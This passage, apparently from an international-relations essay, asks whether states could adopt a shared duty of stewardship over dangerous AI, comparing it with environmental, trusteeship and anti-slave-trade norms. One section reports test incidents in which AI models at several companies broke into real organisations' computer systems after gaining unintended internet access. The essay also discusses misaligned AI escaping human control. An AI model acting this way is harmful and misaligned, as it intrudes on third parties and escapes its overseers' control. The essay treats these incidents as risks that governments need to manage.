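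The exemptions in the Chinese draft suggest a priority other than preventing misuse. The draft does not cover foreigners who use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface, which is how most people would misuse one. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. These gaps make sense if the main purpose is to keep valuable know-how in China while Chinese companies continue to sell abroad. In Floyd's terms, the ministry's motive may be a sincere concern about misuse, but its aim, judging by the rules, is mostly competitive. The American chip controls look similar, because they depend much more on where the buyer is than on how carefully it tests its models.

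As far as is publicly known, neither government has slowed a domestic developer for the sake of other countries or demanded that the other do so. The alert channel comes closest to requiring a sacrifice, since a government that used it would be admitting to its main rival that something had gone wrong. A state's standing does not yet depend on any of this either. The United States was isolated only briefly when it voted against the UN panel.

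### The older institutions

Little has changed on the fourth test. Natorski asked whether AI had altered the way states cooperate, given that companies own the technology and nearly every forum invites them, along with academics and campaigners. He found that states still set the agenda, negotiate the final text among themselves, and control how to carry it out. In the talks on the UN's 2024 digital compact, the developing countries' main bloc insisted on "a States-led process". At Seoul, the companies' pledges and the governments' declarations were separate documents.

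Agreements on AI have left state sovereignty intact, and governments that agree on little else have defended it. China includes respect for sovereignty in its initiatives, and Michael Kratsios defended it for the United States in New Delhi, though in different terms. Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration pairs sovereignty with a responsibility not to damage the environment beyond a state's borders, but no text on AI attaches a comparable condition. The Council of Europe's convention might begin to, but the limits its members accept would mainly concern people's rights.

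War could be the exception. If the United States and China do keep humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, they will have accepted a limit on how states may fight, and other states might come to expect the same of one another. Some support for such limits came earlier. Natorski counts 58 states that had endorsed an American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI by the end of 2024. It is still too early to say that war as an institution has changed, especially as the president of the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference had to cut or soften a call for human control over nuclear weapons.

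Great power management fits the events of late 2026 much better than any new norm does. Two rivals set up a warning channel, talked about the responsibilities of leadership, and excluded everyone else. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called in Shenzhen for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and "strategic stability" is a phrase from nuclear diplomacy. Bull would have recognised this in 1977. He would also have expected great powers to offer the rest of international society something in return for their special position. The five nuclear-weapon states did so, at least on paper, when they promised to disarm, but the United States and China have so far promised only to warn each other.

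## Whether AI could follow the environmental path

Governments accepted a duty to the environment in 1972 after visible accidents and pressure from voters, scientists and a few powerful states. They could declare a similar duty for AI at any time, but the declaration would probably change little without similar causes. No English School writer appears to have argued that responsibility for AI is a primary institution or could become one. *Artificial Intelligence in International Society* (Iskandar, Rasyida and Pradana, 2026) comes closest. It uses Martin Wight's three traditions of thought to describe AI as an object of rivalry, a problem for common rules and a moral responsibility of all humanity. This comparison therefore applies Falkner and Buzan's framework to a case for which they did not design it.

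### From one shared problem to another

Falkner and Buzan suggested in 2019 that environmental stewardship "might be a harbinger of a more functional turn" in the priorities of international society. Most older institutions settle who counts as a state and how states treat one another. Stewardship concerns a problem that states share. After a functional turn, states would organise themselves around more such problems.

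Buzan (2026), in *We Will Need to Be Lucky*, includes AI among the "shared fates" that face humankind. He treats climate change and pandemics as plain threats, and AI, biotechnology and access to space as mixtures of threat and opportunity. He imagines a concert of powers that would begin with specific problems, including scientific advances "that are changing the meaning of being human". An argument from the environment to AI would need four premises:

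1. States can adopt a deep norm in order to deal with a shared problem, and not only to keep order among themselves.
2. Dangerous AI is a shared problem.
3. The causes that led states to accept environmental stewardship, or good substitutes for them, also exist for AI.
4. AI does not affect the older institutions in a way that would stop states from accepting the duty.

The environmental norm is the main evidence that states can adopt a deep norm to deal with a shared problem, but a single case is weak support. Falkner notes that other new norms, such as human rights, have struggled to gain the momentum they would need to become candidates for deep norms. COVID-19 was an early test of the functional turn, and states did badly. In a 2020 interview, *The transformation of global international society and the security agenda*, Buzan called the pandemic a very good example of a shared fate, but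 said the response was already helping to construct something like a cold war between China and the West. By 2026 he thought the great powers were looking after themselves and that none cared much about managing the world's common problems. He expected them to cooperate on such problems only if a steadily worsening climate changed their priorities. The functional turn therefore remains possible, but diplomats working on AI cannot yet count on it.

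Whether dangerous AI is a shared problem depends on the danger. Buzan's test for a shared fate is that nobody can escape it individually. An asteroid heading for the Earth easily meets this test. Terrorism, nuclear proliferation and migration meet it only in part, because a government can also use them against a rival. AI seems to be a mixed case too. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort AI's dangers by cause into misuse by people, misalignment (in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend), and systemic effects such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power.

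A misaligned system that escaped human control would endanger every country, including the one that built it, so the risk is close to a shared one. Most governments would also agree that criminals should not have AI that can design a disease. But a state that uses AI to break into its enemy's power grid regards this as strategy, and concentrated power benefits whoever holds it. A norm of technology stewardship therefore has a better chance if it covers loss of control and misuse by private groups rather than every harm from AI.

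### Worry without a mass movement

Falkner gives the mass movement of the 1960s much of the credit for the environmental norm. Public opinion on AI in the United States looks promising by comparison. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published in October, found that eight in ten adults thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 per cent chose "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". Just under half thought it highly important to compete with China, which is President Trump's reason for refusing to slow down.

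In Falkner's account, pollution became a political danger when governments seemed to be failing at a job they had taken on. Some Americans now talk about AI in a similar way. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained to Ortutay and Sanders that the government was letting companies "do whatever they want", and 67 per cent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. But few respondents thought either party had an advantage on the issue. In the early 1970s, by contrast, Richard Nixon and Edmund Muskie, a leading Democratic senator, were competing for the support of voters worried about pollution.

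Holding an opinion takes no effort, and no protest about AI has come near the size of the first Earth Day. The photograph with Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows "a small group of people" with signs outside New York's City Hall, though one picture is weak evidence of a movement's size. Data centres might give worry about AI a local focus, as dirty rivers once did for environmentalists. Ortutay and Sanders describe data centres as prominent in major races before the midterm elections, but people can oppose a data centre without caring which models run inside it.

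Many people who worry about AI are thinking about their jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the same reporters that he could imagine self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. A government can respond to that worry with retraining or limits on driverless trucks, neither of which involves a duty to other countries. By contrast, Swedish voters who worried about acid rain gave their diplomats a reason to approach other countries, because much of the pollution came from abroad.

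Campaigners have also gone to court. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Environmentalists also used lawsuits early on. In 1966 a few residents of Long Island, including several scientists, sued a county commission to stop it spraying DDT, and some of them founded the Environmental Defense Fund the next year. The federal government banned most uses of DDT in 1972. The San Francisco suit might help to build a movement too, even if the judge dismisses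 it.

### Shared concern, but no agreed measurements

Chinese and American specialists seem to agree more than their governments do. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, a participant in talks between these specialists writes that many experts on both sides share similar concerns regardless of political differences. Their discussions have covered loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks. The participant also sees growing recognition that some risks are too large for any one country to handle.

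Not everyone who studies AI shares this emphasis. In *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, Srivastava and Bullock (2024) mention AI ethics researchers who consider much of the talk about future risks to be hype that distracts from the harm AI already does to marginalised groups. Environmentalists also disagreed about priorities, and still do, so this kind of dispute need not prevent a norm from forming.

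A bigger difference is that nobody can measure a model's dangers the way scientists measure ozone or carbon dioxide. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that opacity is a lasting feature of AI models, because even complete access to a model's weights may not reveal why it produced a given output. In one well-known case, an image classifier mistook huskies for wolves when there was snow in the background. Two governments could examine the same model in good faith and disagree about whether it was safe. Tran lists opacity, the speed of innovation and the dominant role of companies among the reasons that AI is harder to govern than the ozone layer was.

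But governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. Tran points out that regulators have also long approved medicines without fully understanding how they work. Regulators require trials in several phases, make companies disclose the results, and keep watching for side effects after a medicine goes on sale. A similar system for AI could work even if scientists couldn't explain the models, but they would have to agree on the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, still disagree about how to measure what a model can do.

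### Accidents that nobody could photograph

The *Torrey Canyon* oil spill of 1967 helped make environmental concern a political issue. AI's counterparts may be the incidents of summer 2026, in which several companies' models entered real organisations' computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such cases. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report similar events at Meta and Google.

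These incidents would make good turning points in some respects. They happened at several leading companies within a few months, and they concern the danger that is closest to a shared fate. In September, while they were still in the news, the American government proposed that it and China alert each other to serious AI incidents. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one.

In other respects, these incidents are less likely than an oil spill to prompt an international norm. The *Torrey Canyon* fouled beaches in two countries, which gave their governments an obvious grievance and their newspapers pictures to print. A break-in during an AI test gives a foreign government a grievance only if it hears about the break-in, can trace it, and considers it more than one company's bad luck. Many accidents are not enough either. Grey and Segerie cite a public database of more than a thousand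 cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did, such as car crashes and biased hiring, and these have not produced an international duty.

A worse accident could also divide states. In 2020 Buzan noted that American officials had suggested the coronavirus came out of a Chinese laboratory, perhaps intentionally. If a Chinese model shut down hospitals in Europe, some governments would call for common rules, but others would treat the incident as an attack.

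Buzan considers steady deterioration relatively good luck in the case of climate change, because it gives people both a growing reason to cooperate and the time to do it. A sudden catastrophe might leave nothing to cooperate about. By the same reasoning, the best luck with AI would be a series of accidents bad enough to alarm governments but small enough to recover from. Nobody can arrange for that, and Grey and Segerie stress that the worst outcomes would leave no chance to learn from the mistake.

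### Who would sponsor it?

Falkner holds that the environmental norm needed "leadership by powerful states". Sweden proposed the Stockholm conference, and the United States gave it the most support. Britain tried to take on Sweden's role for AI by hosting the first AI safety summit in 2023, and at first the United States helped. Since 2025 the American government has rejected global governance of AI. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, thinks that neither the United States nor China can fully address the risks alone. He expects China to gain influence in international organisations because of American hostility, but adds that those organisations may lose influence.

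China is the more willing sponsor, at least in public, and its scholars have described China and the United States as having common duties. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the leaders' meeting in Beijing in May 2026 with a more pragmatic approach to AI. According to a text from Tsinghua CISS, many countries in the Global South still expect Beijing and Washington to supply public goods and some stability, but avoid aligning with either. Few governments, however, would follow a sponsor whose main rival stayed away. Frontier developers work mainly in these two countries, so a norm that only one of them accepted would leave about half the problem untouched.

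Smaller countries might start without the large ones. In an interview with Oh and Park, *A frenzied transition without hegemony…no one wants to run the world* (2026), Buzan said the most interesting idea he had come across was for middle powers and small states to rebuild institutions from the bottom up and let the United States join when it wanted to. He was thinking especially of trade, in which members gain from cooperating even if a large country stays out. But an agreement on frontier AI among countries that don't build it would have much less effect.

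Tran proposes a more modest role for such countries. The United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's AI commitments, so a technically able country that both trust could certify models, audit developers and translate between the two sets of rules. Tran's examples are South Korea, Singapore and India. These countries delay commitments and align selectively with each side to keep their options open, so they may prefer ambiguity to a clear duty. Still, although Sweden had little power in 1967, its good diplomats and willingness to do the paperwork contributed a lot to the environmental norm.

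### What would poorer countries get?

Developing countries accepted the environmental duty once it came with different obligations for them, as well as money and help with technology. They have comparable complaints about AI. A report from Fudan University describes a new structural inequality in computing power, data, languages and skilled people. It argues that without cooperation, the Global South may remain a supplier of data, a market for products and a "passive" recipient of other countries' rules.

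In a bargain over AI, rich countries could offer finance as subsidised computing power, and technology transfer as training for local engineers, models that work well in local languages, and early warning of security flaws that AI has found. Poorer countries would probably also want seats on the bodies that set safety standards, like those they got on the ozone fund's executive committee. In exchange, they could report incidents, control dangerous uses on their territory and refuse to host developers who wanted to escape the rules.

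The bargain would differ from the one over ozone because the technology being shared is also the hazard. Chemical companies could sell India a safer refrigerant in place of the harmful one, but a published AI model helps criminals as well as hospitals. Developers could instead keep the weights and offer access over the internet, which would let them cut off a dangerous user. That would make poorer countries more dependent on foreign companies, which the Fudan report objects to.

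Poorer countries also have less to bargain with. China and India could have wrecked the ozone treaty by filling their new refrigerators with CFCs, but most developing countries cannot threaten to build frontier AI. They do have votes at the UN, growing markets, and in some cases minerals or cheap electricity, and their position would improve if dangerous models became cheap to make. China complicates the division, as it does for the climate. Buzan notes that calling itself part of the Global South helps China resist responsibility for its emissions. In AI, it is plainly one of the countries that others would expect help from.

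### A duty that touches war

Environmental stewardship barely affected the institutions of rivalry, so a government could accept it without worrying much about its army. An AI norm would affect war, the balance of power and great power management from the start. Buzan contrasts the race to improve AI, which gives states an incentive to compete, with the climate, which they can deal with effectively only through coordination and cooperation across the planet.

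He was blunter with Oh and Park. Asked whether states could regulate the weaponisation of AI, he answered, "I see regulation as impossible." Many actors are investing heavily and want as few constraints as possible. Anyone who proposes restraint also has to explain what happens if the other side doesn't do the same. He finds it hard to imagine how states could overcome this problem without trust.

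Unilateral effort also achieves less in AI than in climate policy. The best outcome Buzan sees for a divided world is a "virtue race", in which the large emitters compete to cut their emissions without an agreement. This would help, since a tonne of carbon dioxide that China doesn't emit stays out of the air whatever the United States does. A laboratory that doesn't build a dangerous model achieves much less if a rival builds it six months later.

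The reply to Buzan is that restraint serves each state's own security when the shared danger is large enough. Falkner observes that even realists, who expect states to worry constantly about relative power, think states would drop that concern entirely if a catastrophe threatened their survival. A misaligned AI system would endanger the winner of the AI race as much as the loser.

A simple model shows when this reply works. Suppose that two rivals can each race ahead or hold back. A state that races while the other holds back gains an advantage worth A. A state that holds back while the other races suffers a loss of L. Each state that races also adds a probability p of a disaster that would cost each of them D. Then

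- if the rival holds back, it is better to hold back when pD > A
- if the rival races, it is better to hold back when pD > L

If pD is smaller than both A and L, each state races whatever the other does, which is the situation Buzan describes. If pD is larger than both, each holds back without any agreement. Suppose falling behind would hurt more than pulling ahead would help, so L is greater than A. When pD is between A and L, a state will hold back if it is confident that its rival will, and race if it isn't. With A at 10, L at 30 and D at 1,000, this range runs from a 1 per cent to a 3 per cent chance of disaster. In this range, a shared norm and reliable inspections could decide whether the states race.

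Buzan's picture of the world gives some reason to think that the great powers are in the middle range. He describes them as mainly defensive, with no wish to run the world, which would make A fairly small without reducing the fear of falling behind. But nobody can measure p, so leaders who want to race can always choose a low estimate. Some also expect to win so decisively that L and A matter more to them than any disaster.

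Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent. Buzan writes that they took all-out war "off the list of rational policy options" for great powers, and he uses this to argue that changed material conditions can alter core practices in international society. The great powers restrained their use of the weapons but kept building them, and competed over their number and quality for decades. An AI norm that arose the same way might cover a few especially dangerous uses or experiments while the general race continued.

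It may be easier to get great powers to take special responsibility for AI than for the climate. *The absence of great power responsibility in global environmental politics* notes that great powers regularly face demands for special responsibility in fields such as security and economic management, and often gain special rights in return, but that norms demanding it for the environment are "notably absent". AI is already a security issue, so the great powers' foreign and defence ministries don't need persuading that it concerns them. That also makes the great powers more likely to settle the matter among themselves.

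### When a few companies hold the technology

Millions of firms and households pollute, but only a handful of companies can build a frontier model, which should in principle make the duty easier to carry out. A few large producers also made most of the world's CFCs, and the treaty became much easier to strengthen once DuPont had substitutes to sell. Ortutay and Sanders report that even leaders of AI companies are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. The chemical industry did not go that far before 1986.

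AI companies have far more at stake than DuPont did. CFCs were a small part of its business, while frontier models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic. A company may sincerely want a general slowdown and still refuse to slow down alone. It may also prefer rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

Srivastava and Bullock expect governments and technology companies to cooperate and compete at the same time, because states want control over AI but also need AI, most of it private, to do their own work. They reject the idea that companies are replacing states. A defence ministry that depends on a company's model has a reason to treat the company leniently. Srivastava and Bullock also say that companies exert power in three ways: directly, for example by lobbying; through a dominant market position; and by shaping what people want and regard as normal. A company could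 use all three in AI safety by lobbying over a law, owning the computers that regulators need for testing, and supplying the terms people use to discuss the risk.

None of this makes a state duty impossible. Under Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration, governments are already responsible for private activities within their jurisdiction, and most of those smelters and tankers were private too. But a government could inspect a smelter with its own chemists, while AI developers have most of the people and computers needed to judge a frontier model. A government would have to build up that capacity before it could honestly promise other states anything.

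### Stewards or rulers?

A steward looks after something on behalf of others, and colonial powers used that idea, under the name of trusteeship, to justify ruling other peoples. In its Covenant of 1919, the League of Nations called the well-being of peoples in former German and Ottoman territories "a sacred trust of civilisation" and gave "advanced nations" the task of governing them. Those nations reported every year to a commission in Geneva, which could criticise but not remove them, and the governed peoples had very little say.

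Critics could raise the same objection to technology stewardship. If the United States and China decided which models were too dangerous for others to have, while keeping such models for their own armed forces, they would have a monopoly and a moral justification for it. The nuclear order already has two classes of state. *Contemporary Great Power Relations* points out that great powers may sacrifice the interests of small and middle powers when they put avoiding conflict with each other first. It asks whether managing tensions between Washington and Beijing could produce a modern partition of Poland at the expense of the Southeast Asian countries with claims in the South China Sea. Buzan warns that resentment of past humiliation is still strong across the Global South and that governments there have learned to use it. Those governments would almost certainly notice that a US-Chinese monopoly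 resembled colonial rule.

In LSE's *What is the role of great powers* (2022), Falkner is sympathetic to great power management but still describes it as "a legitimate form of domination", in which great powers accept that they must sometimes put the common good above their national interests. He calls the existing climate powers "great irresponsibles", a phrase he takes from Hedley Bull.

There is still a good case for special duties, because the countries that host frontier developers create most of the danger and are the only ones that can stop it at the source. The Tsinghua participant concludes that China and the United States both have such duties, since decisions made in Beijing and Washington shape the risk for everyone. It would be absurd to require as much of Vanuatu as of the United States. States already accept, under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities,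 that a shared duty can require more of some states than of others.

Special duties also differ from special rights. A colonial trustee governed other people's land, whereas a technology steward, in the sense used so far, answers to others for what its own companies and laboratories do and gains no authority over anyone else. Other governments could protect that difference by insisting that the strongest states accept foreign inspectors, report to a body in which everyone has a vote, and keep their own military programmes within the limits they ask of others.

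Once many countries could build dangerous models, the strongest states would have to persuade or coerce others, and probably both, so their duty to restrain themselves could gradually become a licence to police everyone else. They might also refuse to take on that duty without a matching privilege, which nobody could offer them for protecting the climate. For AI, the obvious privilege would be a recognised monopoly on the most powerful systems, but that is the privilege smaller states have most reason to refuse.

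## How fast deep norms form and how fast AI advances

Governments adopted the Stockholm Declaration ten years after *Silent Spring* was published, and took another twenty to make the environmental duty universal. If a duty to prevent grave harm from AI took as long, the technology would change many times in the meantime. Even if governments wanted the norm and a great power sponsored it, they might accept it too late.

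### How long states have taken

In his book, Falkner calls the greening of international society "comparatively rapid". In an interview the same year, he told E-International Relations that it was "a fairly slow process". Both descriptions can be true, because the change was quick compared with changes in sovereignty and territoriality, which have hardly changed in centuries, but slow compared with the damage it was meant to stop. The measured speed also depends on where one starts counting, so the table gives a start and an end point for each case.

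| Norm | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Bern conference on protecting nature, 1913 | Stockholm Declaration, 1972 | 59 |
| Environment | *Silent Spring*, 1962 | Stockholm Declaration, 1972 | 10 |
| Environment | Stockholm Declaration, 1972 | Universal recognition at Rio, 1992 | 20 |
| Ozone layer | First scientific warning about CFCs, 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 |
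| Ozone layer | Vienna Convention and reported ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 2 |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | First atomic bombs, 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 23 |
| Ending the slave trade | London abolition society, 1787 | British and American bans, 1807 | 20 |
| Ending the slave trade | London abolition society, 1787 | Joint declaration at Vienna, 1815 | 28 |
| Ending the slave trade | London abolition society, 1787 | Brussels Act against the African trade, 1890 | 103 |
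| Trusteeship, rise | British debate on the East India Company, 1783 | Berlin Act, 1885 | 102 |
| Trusteeship, fall | UN Charter, 1945 | UN declaration on colonial independence, 1960 | 15 |

Most of the short intervals are measured from a late starting point. Diplomats wrote the Montreal Protocol in two years because chemists had already worked on the problem for eleven. The intervals also end at different kinds of events. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a secondary institution, and the bans of 1807 were national laws.

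The slave trade shows that practice can lag decades behind a declaration. Twelve men, most of them Quakers, founded London's abolition society in May 1787, and Parliament banned the British trade in 1807. At the Congress of Vienna in February 1815, eight powers declared the slave trade "repugnant to the principles of humanity and universal morality" but set no date for ending it. Traders shipped roughly three million more Africans across the Atlantic after 1807. Brazil stopped importing slaves only in the early 1850s, after British warships had entered its harbours, and Cuba stopped in the late 1860s.

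To suppress the Atlantic slave trade, Britain kept a naval squadron off West Africa for decades and paid Spain and Portugal to sign treaties against it. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) estimates the cost at nearly 2 per cent of Britain's national income a year for sixty years. No state has spent anything like that on the climate or on making AI safe for other countries.

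### Emergence, cascade and habit

The best-known account of how norms spread is *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink. They divide a norm's life into three stages. In the first, emergence, "norm entrepreneurs" such as the London abolitionists try to persuade governments to adopt a new norm, usually through an organisation that gives them a platform. They act out of conviction or sympathy for the victims.

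In the second stage, the cascade, states adopt the norm largely because other states have. Their leaders want to look legitimate, fit in and think well of themselves, and a government may sign up without pressure from a domestic movement. Finnemore and Sikkink found that a cascade rarely begins before about a third of the world's states have adopted the norm. Which states adopt it also matters, because some are critical to the norm's purpose. A ban on landmines, for example, needed some of the countries that made and used them.

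In the last stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm. Officials learn it in training, lawyers and bureaucrats apply it routinely, and hardly anyone thinks of following it as a choice. Few governments today would debate whether women should vote, for example.

The environmental case fits these three stages fairly well. Emergence lasted until about 1972 and the cascade until 1992, when new ministries and framework laws were spreading to countries that had little green movement of their own. Internalisation remains partial, as the American withdrawals show.

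Care for dangerous AI is still in the emergence stage as a norm, though counting signatures makes this unclear. The 28 countries at Bletchley were about a seventh of the world's states. The New Delhi declaration comfortably passed the one-third mark, but its text was about sharing benefits. The critical states for frontier AI are the United States and China, and neither has accepted a duty to the rest of the world for what its developers build.

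Finnemore and Sikkink thought norms were spreading faster than they used to. Women's suffrage took about eighty years to emerge and another forty to cascade, while norms against violence towards women went from emergence to cascade in less than twenty. They credited the growth of international organisations, especially the UN, where campaigners can take their demands. The landmine ban was faster still. Campaigners formed an international coalition in 1992, and more than 120 countries signed a treaty in December 1997.

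But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left it between December 2025 and February 2026. A norm that cascades in five years has not had time to become a habit, and these governments dropped it when they felt threatened.

### A norm that rose slowly and fell quickly

Colonial trusteeship is a norm that formed and later died out. It began as a demand that a state take responsibility for a company's conduct. In December 1783 Edmund Burke told the House of Commons that political power over others is a trust, to be exercised for their benefit, and that the East India Company had betrayed that trust in India. Parliament increased its control over the company the next year.

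For most of a century this remained mainly a British argument about British rule. It became a duty among states at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, when fourteen governments, none of them African, agreed on rules for claiming African territory. They promised to watch over the "native tribes" and improve their moral and material condition. Many hardly meant it. King Leopold II of Belgium had won recognition for his Congo Free State as a humanitarian project, but he ran it through forced labour, torture and murder.

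The Congo was the norm's first serious test. Britain protested, citing the Berlin Act, and the United States and others eventually joined it. Belgium took the territory from its own king in 1908, and Britain did not recognize the annexation until 1913, when it was satisfied with the reforms. So other states could hold a trustee to account, but only after more than twenty years and a very large number of deaths.

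After the First World War, several of the victors wanted to annex the German and Ottoman possessions, while President Wilson wanted international oversight. The South African statesman Jan Smuts suggested the compromise, in which the victors governed these lands as "mandates" and reported to the League of Nations. In 1945 the UN replaced the mandates with a Trusteeship Council, which came to supervise eleven territories. Governments had now written trusteeship into the founding treaties of two world organisations.

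Trusteeship collapsed within fifteen years. Leaders of the colonised peoples argued that the trustees had abused their trust, a complaint that better trustees could in theory have answered. They also argued that no people is another's ward, an objection that no reform could answer. UN membership rose from 51 in 1945 to 99 by the end of 1960, as former colonies became independent. In December 1960 the General Assembly declared by 89 votes to none that a lack of preparation should never be a pretext for delaying independence. Nine countries abstained, including Britain, France, Portugal and the United States.

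The institutions lasted for decades after the norm ended. The Assembly revoked South Africa's mandate over Namibia in 1966, but Namibia became independent only in 1990, and the Trusteeship Council did not suspend its work until 1994.

The encouraging figure of fifteen years again depends on a rather arbitrary starting date. Counting from 1885, the year of the Berlin Act and the founding of the Indian National Congress, gives 75 years. The final stretch was quick partly because states had already accepted the equality of peoples in the UN Charter, and trusteeship contradicted that principle. It was also quick because every colony that gained independence gained a vote against colonial rule. Nothing comparable would add votes for restraint in AI, since new UN members are now rare and the governments that would have to restrain themselves already belong.

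### Why the durations do not give a rate

The rising norms in the table all succeeded. Failed attempts are missing because they have no finishing date from which to measure how long they took. In the 1919 Covenant, members of the League of Nations agreed that peace required reducing armaments to the lowest safe level, but general disarmament is no closer more than a century later. Human rights have had a universal declaration since 1948 but are still not firmly established among the deepest norms.

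Leaving such cases out can make the average much too low. Suppose campaigners tried to establish ten norms. Five formed, after 10, 20, 20, 23 and 28 years, and the other five still had not formed after 50. The successes took about 20 years on average, but that is too low an estimate for an eleventh attempt, because half of the first ten went more than 28 years without success and some of those will probably never succeed.

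The cases are not independent either. Abolitionists helped make trusteeship respectable, and governments wrote the Brussels Act of 1890 partly to justify colonial rule. Most of the cases also involve the same few powerful states. With so few cases, and start dates that a historian can move by half a century, no statistical method could produce a reliable estimate of how fast deep norms form.

States have gone from widespread public alarm to a joint declaration in ten years at least once, so that pace is possible. Such durations are much weaker evidence of what is likely, and any timetable for AI based on them assumes that a norm will form.

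### How fast AI is moving

The most widely cited measure of how fast AI is advancing comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task that it is predicted to have a 50 per cent chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs, which is usually several times longer than the AI takes. To estimate the horizon, METR gives a model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to how its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

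METR (2026) reports that in its original data the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months, which presumably describes the more recent models. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/d)

which is about 3.3 for seven months and 8 for four. Over the ten years from *Silent Spring* to Stockholm, even the slower rate would multiply it by about 145,000. Nobody should extrapolate that far, but it gives an idea of how differently the two processes move.

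AI has advanced faster than some people who follow it closely expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, recalls guessing in January that the best AI time horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. By early March, a new model had already reached about 12 hours. That measurement was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. METR has since warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

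A reanalysis suggests that the trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

Other measures also show rapid change. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent at first. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

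The cost of AI is also falling. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that cost a million dollars in computing would cost about $450 after three years. As more actors become able to afford such tasks, a norm that two governments could uphold between them would soon need many others to follow it.

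There are good reasons to think these numbers exaggerate what AI can do at work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, but those measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives new METR results that include work requiring judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

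In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extended the METR trend to September 2026 and got a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent reliability. Internal figures from OpenAI and Google imply horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown much more slowly than the forecasts predict. Critics object that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, and that Anthropic, which has published less, may be well ahead. These objections seem unlikely to explain the entire gap, which is more than a hundredfold.

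The strongest reason to expect still faster progress is that AI now helps to build AI. METR investigated this at Anthropic for three months and concluded, according to Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders, including other governments, can't check the number.

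### Two calendars side by side

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible. Earlier in 2026 he would have said this was at least most of a decade away. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil also gives about a 20 per cent chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. His opponent in the debate, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance above 50 per cent.

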